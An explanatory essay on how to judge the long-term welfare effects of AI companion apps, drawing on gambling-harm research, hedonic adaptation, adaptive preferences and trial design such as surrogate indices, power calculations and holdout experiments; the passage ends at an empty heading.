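Researchers often use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) to identify problem gamblers. Its nine questions include whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose, and each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always). A total of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 to 7 as moderate risk, and 8 or more as problem gambling.

A score of 8 doesn't tell us how much worse the person's life is. Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, therefore compared 2,603 Australian gamblers on a scale of health-related quality of life, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death. They weighted the groups to make them similar in background and adjusted for other conditions, such as anxiety and heavy drinking. They then calculated the total loss in the state of Victoria from

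total loss = number of adults × share in the group × average loss per person

| PGSI group | Share of people | Loss per person | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (1–2) | 9.7% | 0.005 (not clearly above zero) | 14.6% |
| Moderate risk (3–7) | 3.5% | 0.050 | 52.6% |
| Problem gambling (8 or more) | 1.1% | 0.099 | 32.8% |

On these figures, a problem gambler loses twice as much as a moderate-risk gambler, but two thirds of the total loss falls outside the most severe group because the milder groups are larger. Public health researchers call this pattern the prevention paradox. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* explains Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King's objection that the pattern can result from setting the threshold for harm too low. If regret over a lost bet and the loss of a home each count as one harm, the many people with mild regrets will account for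 most of the total.

Browne and colleagues avoid that problem by weighting each group by how bad its condition is, but the weights are disputed. Two earlier studies asked people to judge descriptions of life with gambling problems, and put the loss for problem gamblers at 0.44 to 0.54. Applying those studies' lowest weights to the table would make the total about eight times as large and reduce the most severe group's share to about 18%. By contrast, *The association between health-related quality of life and problem gambling severity* (Moore, Pryce and colleagues, 2024) found no significant loss in England after adjusting for other conditions. But its matched sample included only 23 people in the most severe group, and only one of the five parts of its health measure concerned mental health.

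The total burden is therefore very uncertain. There is somewhat better evidence that much of it falls outside the most severe group, but this depends on moderate-risk gamblers, since Browne and colleagues found no clear loss among low-risk ones. The most serious harms are more concentrated in the most severe group. The systematic review *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* found that severe psychological distress was most common among problem gamblers. Muggleton and colleagues found some harm even at low levels of gambling, but deaths and unemployment rose markedly among the heaviest gamblers.

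### An average that hides a large loss

Suppose 1,000 people use a companion app for a year. It raises life satisfaction by 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for 970 of them, and lowers it by 1.5 points for the other 30, who become dependent on it. The average effect is

(970 × 0.05 − 30 × 1.5) / 1,000 = +0.0035 points

If the standard deviation were 2 points, a trial with 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users would have a margin of error of about 0.18 points. The researchers would therefore accurately report no detectable effect, even though 30 people would be much worse off.

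Counting people who are doing badly would work better. If 100 of the non-users score 4 or below, and all 30 harmed users drop into that range, the count among users is 130. The trial would still detect this difference only a little over half the time. The 30 harmed users may also be different people each year. In the Massachusetts cohort, about two and a half times as many people had a problem at some point as had one in a typical survey. With the same turnover, 7% or 8% of the app's users would be harmed at some point over six years.

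The total gain is slightly larger than the total loss, so an evaluator who adds them up would approve the app. Whether a barely noticeable gain for 970 people makes up for a serious loss for 30 is a moral question, and an evaluator who reports only the average takes a position on it without telling the reader.

A company may also depend on revenue from the people it harms. Fortune reports research by Rachel Volberg that found problem and at-risk gamblers made up 7% of Connecticut residents but supplied 71% of the state's legal gambling revenue. This is less of a concern when a chatbot company charges a flat fee than when it sells additional messages or features.

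### Where the comparison breaks down

Gambling is unusually easy to study because the same record can measure both how much people gamble and part of the harm, which is the money they lose. A $500 loss is $500 whatever the bettor says in a survey. A chatbot's usage log, by contrast, may look the same whether someone spent an hour on useful practice for a job interview or lost an hour of sleep.

The average gambler loses money because the operator keeps a share of the bets, so any benefit must come from enjoyment or company. Chatbots can leave people with something of lasting value, such as a finished application or the confidence to have a difficult conversation, so heavy chatbot use is weaker evidence of harm than heavy gambling is.

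Addiction to chatbots is much less well established than addiction to gambling. *A mapping review of research on gambling harm in three regulatory environments* notes that gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Researchers have begun developing questionnaires for chatbot dependence, but they have no equivalent of the Massachusetts study, and the panel studies of companion use described earlier lasted about a year. We don't yet know how many people who seem dependent on a chatbot this year would recover without help, or how many would relapse.

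Researchers also have fewer records of the harms that matter most for companion AI. A bank can see when a gambler misses a mortgage payment, but no company or public agency has a record of the friends Tomas didn't make.

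## What should an evaluator conclude when a benefit fades?

Suppose a trial finds that people with a companion app were in a better mood than the comparison group in the first week, but no better after a month. The app may have improved their mood for a few weeks and then had no further effect, or it may be harming them in a way that a mood survey can't detect. To find out, an evaluator needs to know what the app replaced and whether the users' standards have changed.

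### Passing pleasures still count

Fading alone isn't evidence of harm. A good holiday improves people's mood for a week or two, and they don't usually consider it a mistake once the effect wears off. The same is true of most good purchases. If an app makes some days better and none worse, its total effect is positive however fast the benefit shrinks. Fading does make the total smaller, which matters to someone deciding whether to pay for a year in advance.

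Sometimes only the feeling fades, as it did for the Latin American families with better houses. Someone who got a pay rise after rehearsing the request with a chatbot may feel no happier six months later but still have the higher salary.

But an app can leave someone worse off even when their mood returns to its starting point. Suppose Tomas's mood averages 6 before he downloads the app, rises to 6.2, and is back at 6 some months later. If the climbing club would have raised it to 6.05 by then without the app, the app is lowering his daily mood by 0.05 points, and comparing his mood before and after won't show this.

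### Good for a month, bad for a year

Small losses like this add up. Suppose the app at first adds 0.2 points a day to Tomas's mood, and this benefit halves every two weeks. The app also displaces an activity worth a steady 0.05 points a day. After t days, the net daily effect is

n(t) = 0.2 × 2^(−t/14) − 0.05

and the total over the first T days is

N(T) ≈ 4.04 × (1 − 2^(−T/14)) − 0.05T

One unit of the total is one point of mood for one day. If he used the app forever, its fading pleasure would add up to 4.04 units (0.2 × 14 / ln 2).

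By day 28 the pleasure has halved twice, to 0.05, so the net daily effect is zero. The running total peaks then at 1.6, after which it falls, turning negative at about day 79. After a year it is −14.2, which is equivalent to Tomas being one point less happy for two weeks.

| | With displacement | Without displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Net effect on day 1 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Net effect at week 4 | 0 | +0.05 |
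| Total over four weeks | +1.6 | +3.0 |
| Total over one year | −14.2 | +4.0 |

With displacement, an evaluator would call the app beneficial based on the day 1 rating, useless based on a week 4 survey, and harmful based on the one-year total. Without displacement, all three figures are positive.

The first two measurements would barely distinguish the two cases. People who rate a chat rarely account for what they would otherwise have done, so the day 1 ratings would probably be the same. At week 4 the cases differ by 0.05 points. If the standard deviation of mood is 2 points, a trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. But over a year it adds up to 18 points.

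Tomas is unlikely to notice the loss, because the app never feels bad and still adds 0.004 points on day 79. The best time to stop for his mood is day 28, when he still enjoys the app a little.

This can happen even if the displaced activity is worth little. Over a year, any steady loss above 0.011 points a day (4.04 / 365) outweighs the pleasure, and that threshold is about an eighteenth of the app's initial benefit.

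The weakest assumption is that Tomas adapts to the app but not to the activity it displaced. If the value of both halved every two weeks, the app would stay ahead and the total would approach +3. The assumption is fairly safe for something he already did, such as seeing old friends, because he had adapted to it before the app and its remaining benefit would probably have lasted. It is less safe for a club he never joined, where the excitement of new friends might also have faded. The result also depends on the app's benefit fading almost to nothing. If that benefit levelled off at 0.06 points a day, the app would remain slightly better than what it replaced.

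There is little evidence on how often companions displace something better. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge reports that one person in 50 said they had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, describes a woman who became less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and others who spent less time with friends. People can notice losses like these, but they can't report on friends they never met, so such figures could be too low. But an evening with a chatbot instead of a person isn't always a loss, since some evenings with people are unpleasant.

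### Is welfare the sum of the moments?

The totals above measure Kahneman's experienced utility, which can show that a choice made someone worse off. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) accept that advantage but argue that adding up mood gives too little weight to losses people adapt to.

Their main example is people with a colostomy, a surgical opening that empties the bowel into a bag. These patients reported moods similar to those of other people. The researchers asked them to imagine they had ten years to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months. If mood were all that mattered to them, they would have been giving up 15% of their remaining lives for almost no gain.

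The patients might have been wrong about how much happier they would be without the colostomy. Loewenstein and Ubel tested a similar possibility in another study by having people reflect on how their feelings about past events had faded. This kind of exercise had made people more optimistic about life with a disability, but it didn't significantly change how much time they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid one. The mood surveys may also have missed some unhappiness. *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller, 2023) reviews the research and finds that disabled people have significantly lower wellbeing on average, so adaptation may be less complete than the colostomy study suggests.

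People also seem to care about when good and bad things happen. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which people compared imaginary patients and could shorten a patient's healthy life in exchange for better care in the last month. The median trade was more than seven months of healthy life, which makes no sense if welfare is a simple sum. The choices were hypothetical, but they are a reason to doubt that adding up a user's mood over a year captures everything the user values.

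Loewenstein and Ubel suggest giving most weight to the choices of people who have been thoroughly informed about how each option will feel, rather than going back to trusting whatever people choose. For a companion app, that would mean telling new users how quickly enjoyment usually fades and what earlier users stopped doing, and then respecting their decision.

Informing people well is difficult. Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two imaginary operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. After the first, the other 20% died of the cancer. After the second, 16% died of it and 4% survived with one of four complications. Over 90% of people preferred each complication to death, yet most chose the first operation, against their own stated preferences, even though they had all the relevant facts.

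Another proposal, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, is to disregard choices made when something had distorted the person's thinking, such as an alcoholic's choice to drink during a craving. But if Tomas resolves at noon to go to bed early, then opens the app at midnight, someone still has to decide which choice reflects what he wants. Loewenstein and Ubel suspect that people make such decisions by asking which choice would leave the person better off, which is the question the method was supposed to answer.

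### Contentment with less

The colostomy patients had got used to their condition but still wanted to be rid of it. People's wants can also adapt. When Tomas moved to the city, he wanted someone to call him on a Saturday. Suppose that after a year with the app he no longer wants this and tells a researcher he is content. His mood is normal, he has what he wants, and he would give up nothing to have more friends, so no survey of moods or wants would detect a loss.

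Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made a similar point about poverty in lectures published as *The Standard of Living* (1985). He describes someone who is poor, overworked and ill but has learned to be satisfied. It would be strange to conclude that this person is doing well. Happiness is valuable, Sen argues, but so are other things, and people with few prospects often stop hoping for what they can't get. He therefore judges a life by what a person can do and be, which he calls capabilities.

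Jon Elster's *Sour grapes*, first published in 1982, takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox dislikes the grapes only because it can't have them, so its dislike can't justify keeping them out of reach. An evaluator who counted only the fox's wants would miss this and conclude that losing the grapes did it no harm. The problem may be worse with companion AI, because a company might profit if its users lose interest in other people, whereas nobody profited from the fox's change of mind.

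Wanting less can also be wise. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few critics would dismiss such preferences entirely. A man who decides after a divorce that two good friends are enough may have learned what suits him. Elster is concerned with changes that happen without the person realizing it.

The philosopher Serene Khader offers a stricter test, which Ingrid Robeyns sets out in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. A preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and probably wouldn't have arisen in better ones. Tomas's preference might meet all three criteria if he lost interest in friends during a lonely year. But Khader warns against mistaking practical constraints for psychological ones, and against overlooking trade-offs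 that people make knowingly. For example, a nurse who works nights may prefer a chatbot to a social club because the club meets while she is asleep.

It is unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's finding that past disadvantage strongly influenced whether British sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. But she quotes David Clark's judgement that the evidence from development studies gives "only limited support" to the argument.

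The evidence for chatbots is even thinner. One person interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* had become less concerned with finding a human partner, but the Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's trial briefly wanted company more. The sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial seems to have raised people's standards for human company rather than lowered their hopes. Either change could lead someone to withdraw from friends, but a person with higher standards would report being dissatisfied, while one with lower hopes would report being content.

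### Do companions exploit lonely people?

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps can harm people who remain attached to them. They build on the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises fulfilment but hinders it. People open a companion app to feel less lonely, but the company earns more if they keep using it and loses a customer if they make friends and leave. It can therefore profit by prolonging their loneliness. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox.

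They describe three mechanisms. Constant affirmation leads users to rely on the app to manage their emotions, which makes it hard to leave. The relationship is also one-sided, because only the user can be hurt and the company can change the character whenever it likes. Finally, the app can replace other people, so users get less practice at human relationships, which take more work.

The argument gives evaluators a good reason to look for harm, but it doesn't establish that harm occurs. Dentists also earn money from bad teeth, and most still treat the decay. Muldoon and Parke accept that the interests of companies and users partly coincide, and that these dynamics don't affect every user. They also leave out general assistants, whose makers have different incentives, although most people who use AI for company use one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on loneliness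 and dependence as mixed. The incentive for companion apps could become stronger if they turn to advertising, which earns more the longer people use the app. The investment firm Ark Invest estimates the apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could increase this fivefold.

Muldoon and Parke also argue that a chatbot can't give real reciprocity, whatever the user feels. If reciprocity is good in itself, even a contented user is missing something. But the app has harmed that user only if they would otherwise have had reciprocity. Someone who would have spent the evening alone lacks it with or without the app.

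One reply to them appeals to autonomy. If an adult understands what an AI companion is and prefers it, others have little standing to overrule that choice. In Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, people who confided in chatbots often began by explaining that they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, find no good objection in principle to friendship with AI, though they allow for practical worries.

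This reply could mean that Tomas knows best what is good for him, or that the decision is his even if he is wrong. The first is doubtful, because someone can know exactly what a chatbot is and still misjudge how they will feel in six months. The second is more convincing, and an evaluator can accept it and still find that the app harms him, just as doctors say that smoking is harmful without claiming the right to take away a patient's cigarettes.

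Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, takes a middle position, arguing that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy, but that policy should protect people's capabilities without making people use them. On this view, it matters whether Tomas could still make friends if he wanted to, but he is free not to. As Robeyns points out, though, people may wrongly believe they lack an option, and an observer could then mistake their resignation for a free choice.

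Autonomy is a weaker defence when the user can't understand the product. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* points out that someone with dementia may not know they are talking to a machine. In one study it cites, 69% of older adults were uncomfortable with the idea of being allowed to believe an artificial companion was human.

Another reply concerns people with few alternatives. The psychologist Paul Bloom, interviewed in Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), argues that critics should consider what companions could offer lonely people. A widower who can't leave the house may give up nothing but television, which would put him in the right-hand column of the table, where even a fading benefit is a gain. *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (Bloom, 2025) raises the concern that the discomfort of loneliness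 shapes people in useful ways, which applies more to Tomas. If that discomfort would have driven him to the climbing club, relieving it also does him some harm.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow rejects AI companions even for isolated older people. In Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, he says that feeling less lonely for a moment "doesn't change the fact that they're still alone". That is true, but it doesn't show that the widower would be better off without the app. Sparrow's objection has more force against a council choosing whether to pay for chatbots or visitors, because the council, unlike the widower, can decide how many people visit him. The app could be good for him as things stand but bad for him if it gives the council a reason to cancel the visits.

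### What would justify a verdict?

Evaluators don't always have to settle the dispute between these theories. Sen describes a rule called dominance, under which one life is better than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. To apply it, an evaluator must first choose a time period, a realistic alternative to the product, and the smallest difference that would matter.

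A product is beneficial if, over the whole period, it clearly improves at least one important outcome and the data rule out a meaningful loss on the others, including friendships and sleep. This can be true even if the benefit fades. A product is harmful if it clearly worsens an important outcome and the data rule out a meaningful gain elsewhere. An evaluator can call a product neutral only if the estimates are precise enough to rule out both meaningful gains and meaningful losses. By that standard, Kirk and colleagues came close to showing that warmth was neutral for emotional health over a month, while Guingrich and Graziano's trial was too small to show that Replika was neutral for loneliness.

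Many products will have mixed effects. If an app improves mood but causes users to lose some friendships, it is neither better nor worse on every outcome, so someone has to weigh the gain against the loss. It seems best to leave this to users if they know how the benefit usually fades, can stop without much distress and have a real alternative. A user who returns after a month's break gives better evidence that the trade is worth it than one who has never stopped. When those conditions aren't met, the evaluator should give more weight to outcomes such as friendships and sleep, and less to the user's contentment. But an evaluator who thinks that a product has lowered people's hopes should have evidence of it, such as a randomized trial in which users' interest in human company falls relative to that of non-users.

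Heavy use alone doesn't justify a verdict of harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) proposes that emotional reliance on AI becomes excessive when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy, regardless of how intense it is. The verdict may also differ between users of the same product. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system can intensify users' existing emotional states, with good, neutral or bad outcomes. If so, an evaluator should judge the effect on each group of users separately where the data allow.

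In the invented example, an evaluator who has only the week 4 mood survey should not reach a verdict yet, because the survey can't show which column of the table Tomas is in. Evidence that app users went out with friends less often than the comparison group could show this seven weeks before his running total turns negative.

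## How must a study be designed to detect a lasting effect?

Companies rarely test a product change long enough to learn its lasting effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on these platforms last three days to three months, although the companies care most about results over a quarter or a year.

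Most of the experts thought that effects seldom change direction later. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months of data 95% of the time. In one exception, Facebook switched off some of its measures against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. All these results concern business outcomes such as return visits, so they are weak evidence about how often early and late effects on welfare agree.

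### Who takes part, and what would they do otherwise?

Results apply most directly to the kind of people who took part. If researchers pay adults who have never used a companion app to try one, they learn about people who would try it for money. To learn about people who seek out a companion, they could recruit users as they sign up and make a random half wait three months for access. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short tests of existing users include too many highly active people, since someone who opens an app once a month may not appear in a one-week test.

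The comparison group should do what users would otherwise have done, which usually means that researchers leave them alone and record how they spend their time. A second comparison group could try a strong alternative, such as texting a fellow student, to help a university decide what to fund. Every group should answer the same surveys on the same dates. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the researchers had no weekly answers to compare with those of chatbot users.

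### How long should a study last?

A trial has to last longer than the slowest change that matters. Friendships lapse over months, for example, even though novelty may wear off within weeks. Experts at the workshop said that when a social media company changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily use can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap keeps halving every month, a two-week test would capture about 29% of the final effect and a three-month test about 88%.

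Because relief after a chat can pass within a day, researchers should also survey people at random times, including on days without a chat.

A study should keep surveying people after they stop using the product. If a benefit lasts, users probably learned something or changed something in their lives. If it disappears at once, the product gave relief only while they used it. If they feel worse for a few weeks and then better than before, they had probably become dependent. The surveys have to continue past those weeks, or quitting will seem to have done only harm.

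### Estimating how fast a benefit fades

To tell a fading effect from a stable one, researchers need to measure people at least three times, once before they start using the AI, once early on and once later. With only a baseline and one later survey, an effect of 0.1 SD could be stable, shrinking from 0.2 or still growing.

Two surveys after the start can show that an effect has shrunk, but not where it will level off. For that, researchers need at least three. Suppose the effect approaches a level L, and a share r of the remaining gap is left after each month. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the effects after one, two and three months, then

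r = (E₂ − E₃) / (E₁ − E₂)

L = E₃ − (E₂ − E₃) × r / (1 − r)

Suppose three surveys find effects of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.11 SD. The second drop is half the first, and if each later drop is half the one before it, the benefit will level off at 0.08 SD. But if the third effect is 0.10 SD instead of 0.11, the second drop is two-thirds of the first, and the same method predicts that the benefit will level off at only 0.02 SD. Even with 1,570 people in each group, the margin of error on each effect is about 0.07 SD, much larger than the 0.01 SD change that produced these different forecasts. Researchers who want to forecast the final level therefore need more than three surveys and should report a range for it.

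*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) shows how hard it can be to detect whether a benefit is fading. The researchers measured people's distress before a single session with a chatbot, a week later and a month later. After a month, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the comparison group, a smaller gap than after a week. But among the 150 people who answered both follow-up surveys, the comparison group had caught up by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26), so the benefit may have been fading or stable. Because distress was still falling in both groups, anyone who followed only the chatbot users would have thought the benefit was growing.

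### What five designs can show

| Design | What it estimates | For whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-user trial | Effect of starting | People willing to start when asked | They may differ from people who seek the product out |
| Encouragement | Effect of use that results from an offer | People who use the product only because of the offer | The offer may affect welfare in other ways |
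| Deactivation experiment | Effect of stopping | Established users willing to stop | Stopping may not undo the effects of starting |
| Long-term holdout | Effect of a new version compared with an old one | Current users | Everyone still has the product |
| Panel study of changes within a person | Whether people fare worse when they use the product more | People whose use changes | Something else may change at the same time |

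Zhao and colleagues expect deactivation experiments to become more important, because new-user trials require people who don't already use AI, and there will be fewer and fewer of them.

In an encouragement design, everyone is free to use the product, but researchers give a random half a reason to, such as a free subscription. Suppose 30% of the people with the offer use the app, compared with 10% of the others, and those with the offer are better off by 0.02 SD on average. If the offer affects welfare only by getting people to use the app, the effect on the people it persuaded is

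0.02 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1 SD

Researchers can randomly encourage people to use a product, which is useful when they can't reasonably force it on people or take it away. This design assumes that the encouragement affects well-being only by changing how much people use the product. That assumption can fail. A free subscription saves money for people who would have paid anyway, and a friendly weekly reminder might cheer someone up even if they never open the app.

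In a long-term holdout, a company keeps a random group of users on an older version of its product for months or years. When Facebook began sending some users only its most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but more than the comparison group after a year. Holdouts can also last long enough to study welfare. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a survey of 53,166 Facebook users nine years into an experiment in which a random group saw no ads. The researchers asked how much money people would need to give up Facebook for a month, to test whether years of advertising had made it less valuable to them.

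That survey could include only people who were still on Facebook. If ads had driven many users away, those who stayed would have been unusually tolerant of ads. But users with and without ads had held their accounts for similar lengths of time, which suggests that this bias was small.

A panel study can separate changes within a person from differences between people. Suppose Anna uses a chatbot for 2 hours a week and scores 40 for loneliness, while Ben uses one for 10 hours and scores 56. Comparing them suggests that each weekly hour adds 2 points. But if both score only a quarter of a point higher in months when they use it for an extra hour a week, most of the gap between them has some other cause. Researchers estimate the change within a person by comparing each person's use with that person's own average. They need more than two surveys, because with only two, one odd answer can look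 like a change. They still can't rule out that a bad month at work increased both chatbot use and loneliness.

The same caution applies to the heavy users in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) reports that an updated analysis found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. This weakens the earlier finding that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier. The main remaining result is the association between heavier use and worse outcomes.

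### How Google measured what users had learned

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google tested whether people who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, the difference in clicks at the end reflects both what is on the page that day and what people have learned. Google then showed both groups the same pages, so any remaining difference came from the previous three months.

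For example, suppose that once everyone sees the same pages, people who used to see few ads click on 5% of the ads, while people who used to see many click on 4.7%. Learning has lowered the second group's click rate by 6%.

This method gives no results until the three months are over, so Google added another comparison. Each day, it picked a fresh random set of users from a large pool who normally saw the standard version, and showed them the new version for that day only. It compared them with people who had been seeing the new version all along. Both groups saw the same kind of page that day, but only one had weeks of experience with it. Across ten changes to the ads system, the learned effect grew quickly and then levelled off, roughly following

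U(t) = U_final × (1 − e^(−kt))

where k is the speed of learning. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that what people learned depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, even though a short test might have suggested that more ads would bring in more money.

A chatbot company could use the same method by giving one group a warm model and another a neutral model for three months, and then giving everyone the neutral model. If the people who had used the warm model were still less satisfied with their friends, that would be an effect of the past three months, not of that day's conversation. But the company would have to survey people instead of counting clicks. Losing a warm companion could also upset users in a way that a change in ads wouldn't, so the surveys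 would have to continue until the distress had passed.

### How many people does a study need?

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. With two groups of equal size, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

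| Effect | People per group | People per group to recruit if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 220 |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 490 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 1,960 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 7,850 |

Most of the effects of chatbots and social media described so far are 0.2 SD or smaller. In the encouragement example, the researchers would have to detect a difference of 0.02 SD between people who got the offer and people who didn't, which would take about 39,000 people in each group.

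Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for people's starting scores. If early and late scores have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the number needed, so about 800 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. Showing that an effect has faded from 0.2 to 0.1 SD would take more people, about 940 per group with the same correlation.

A trial that is too small can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, an estimate for loneliness had to reach about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the experiment would either have missed it or overstated it by at least about 80%.

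### When people drop out

Recruiting extra people makes up for the sample lost to dropout, but it doesn't remove the bias when the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose an app has no effect, but 10% of its users leave the study and nobody leaves the comparison group. If those who leave are 0.5 SD worse off than the average user, the remaining users will look about 0.06 SD better off than the comparison group, which is as large as the measured benefit of quitting Facebook.

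Researchers should pay participants for answering surveys whether or not they use the app, and keep surveying those who stop. The main analysis should compare everyone assigned to the app with everyone assigned to the comparison group. Leaving out those who gave up after a week would exclude many of the people who disliked the app.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that a month of frequent participation is feasible. Participants could miss one session a week and received a bonus for each week they completed. Of those who had at least one session, 91% finished, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

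### When a null result is informative

A null result is good evidence that a product is neutral only if the confidence interval rules out every effect large enough to matter, so researchers should decide before the trial what the smallest such effect is. If they choose 0.1 SD, an interval from −0.3 to 0.3 SD leaves open both a substantial benefit and a substantial harm.

Another version of Kirk and colleagues' paper estimates the effect of warmth on emotional health at 0.00 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This rules out an average effect of 0.1 SD over four weeks, but it does not rule out serious harm to a few people or an effect that appears later.

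Showing that a product's effect is smaller than a chosen limit, d, takes more people than detecting an effect of size d. If the true effect is zero, researchers need about 21/d² people per group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval will lie between −d and d. That is 2,100 people per group for a limit of 0.1 SD and 8,400 for 0.05 SD. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users, which is a reason to choose a low limit for a popular product.

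### Predicting later welfare from early measurements

Because long trials are slow, researchers sometimes rely on a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that they use to predict a later outcome they haven't yet observed. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of these measurements into one prediction. Suppose a four-week trial of an app measures mood and time with friends. A separate panel study has measured the same two things, along with life satisfaction a year later. The researchers use the panel to calculate

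surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

Researchers calculate the life satisfaction Y they would expect each person in the trial to have after a year, given that person's early measurements S and background X. They then compare these expected values between the groups.

In the simplest case, they multiply each early effect by its weight in the panel. If the app raises mood by 0.10 SD and reduces time with friends by 0.10 SD, and the weights are 0.3 and 0.2, the predicted effect on life satisfaction is

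0.3 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = +0.01 SD

Mood alone would have given a prediction of +0.03 SD.

The method needs three assumptions. Any differences between the trial's groups at the start must be due to chance or to background traits that the researchers adjust for. The early measurements must capture every way the app affects later life satisfaction. The link between those measurements and later life satisfaction must be the same in the panel as in the trial. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't test these assumptions with only the short trial and the panel.

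The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme that researchers had followed for nine years. They used employment, earnings and welfare payments from the first year and a half to estimate the programme's long-run effect on employment, and came close to the actual figure. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in predicting a company's revenue over 18 months. But early earnings and revenue are closely tied to later ones, whereas enjoying a chatbot may have little to do with having friends a year later.

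With companion AI, the assumptions could easily fail. People who enjoy their evenings may fare better a year later partly because they spend those evenings with friends. A prediction based on enjoyment would then be too favorable for an app that makes evenings enjoyable without friends. In the earlier example, Tomas would give the app the same rating on day 1 whether his total for the year turned out positive or negative, so no formula based only on that rating could predict which it would be.

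*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention. Hidden differences between people are another problem. Someone with a lot of free time may use a product heavily both this month and next year, even if the early use doesn't cause the later use. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to account for such differences when researchers can't observe them directly.

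A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome when a company tries to raise the surrogate directly. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that knows people who return after 7 days tend to still be there after 60. If it starts sending everyone a notification on day 7, more people will return that day, but they may be no more likely to stay. The experts agreed that a company can't check a surrogate without running at least some long experiments, and that a surrogate that works for one kind of change may mislead for another. An evaluator of companion AI could start with a few year-long trials that measure both early reactions and later welfare, then use the early measurements to judge similar changes.

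### Updates and effects on other people

A company may change its model several times during a year-long trial. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o throughout experiments that ran until April 2026. A fixed model makes the results easy to interpret, but it can be out of date by the time they appear.

Alternatively, researchers can study access to the product as it changes. If everyone starts in January and the company updates the model in March, researchers can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of two months' use. If start dates are staggered, some people will have used the app for months when the update arrives and others for only a week, so researchers can estimate the two effects separately.

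Trials that randomize individuals also miss effects on other people. Hohnhold and colleagues note that Google couldn't measure how advertisers responded to a change by randomizing users. A trial of a companion app could miss the effects on a partner who feels ignored or a friend who has lost someone to confide in. Researchers could survey those people too, or randomize whole groups, such as student dormitories, and survey all residents, including those who never use the app.

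Randomizing whole dormitories requires more people than randomizing individuals, because residents of the same dormitory tend to resemble one another. The required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of people per dormitory and c is the share of the variation in scores that lies between dormitories. With m at 50 and c at 0.02, the factor is about 2, so detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would require about 3,100 people, or 62 dormitories, in each condition.

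### Protecting participants

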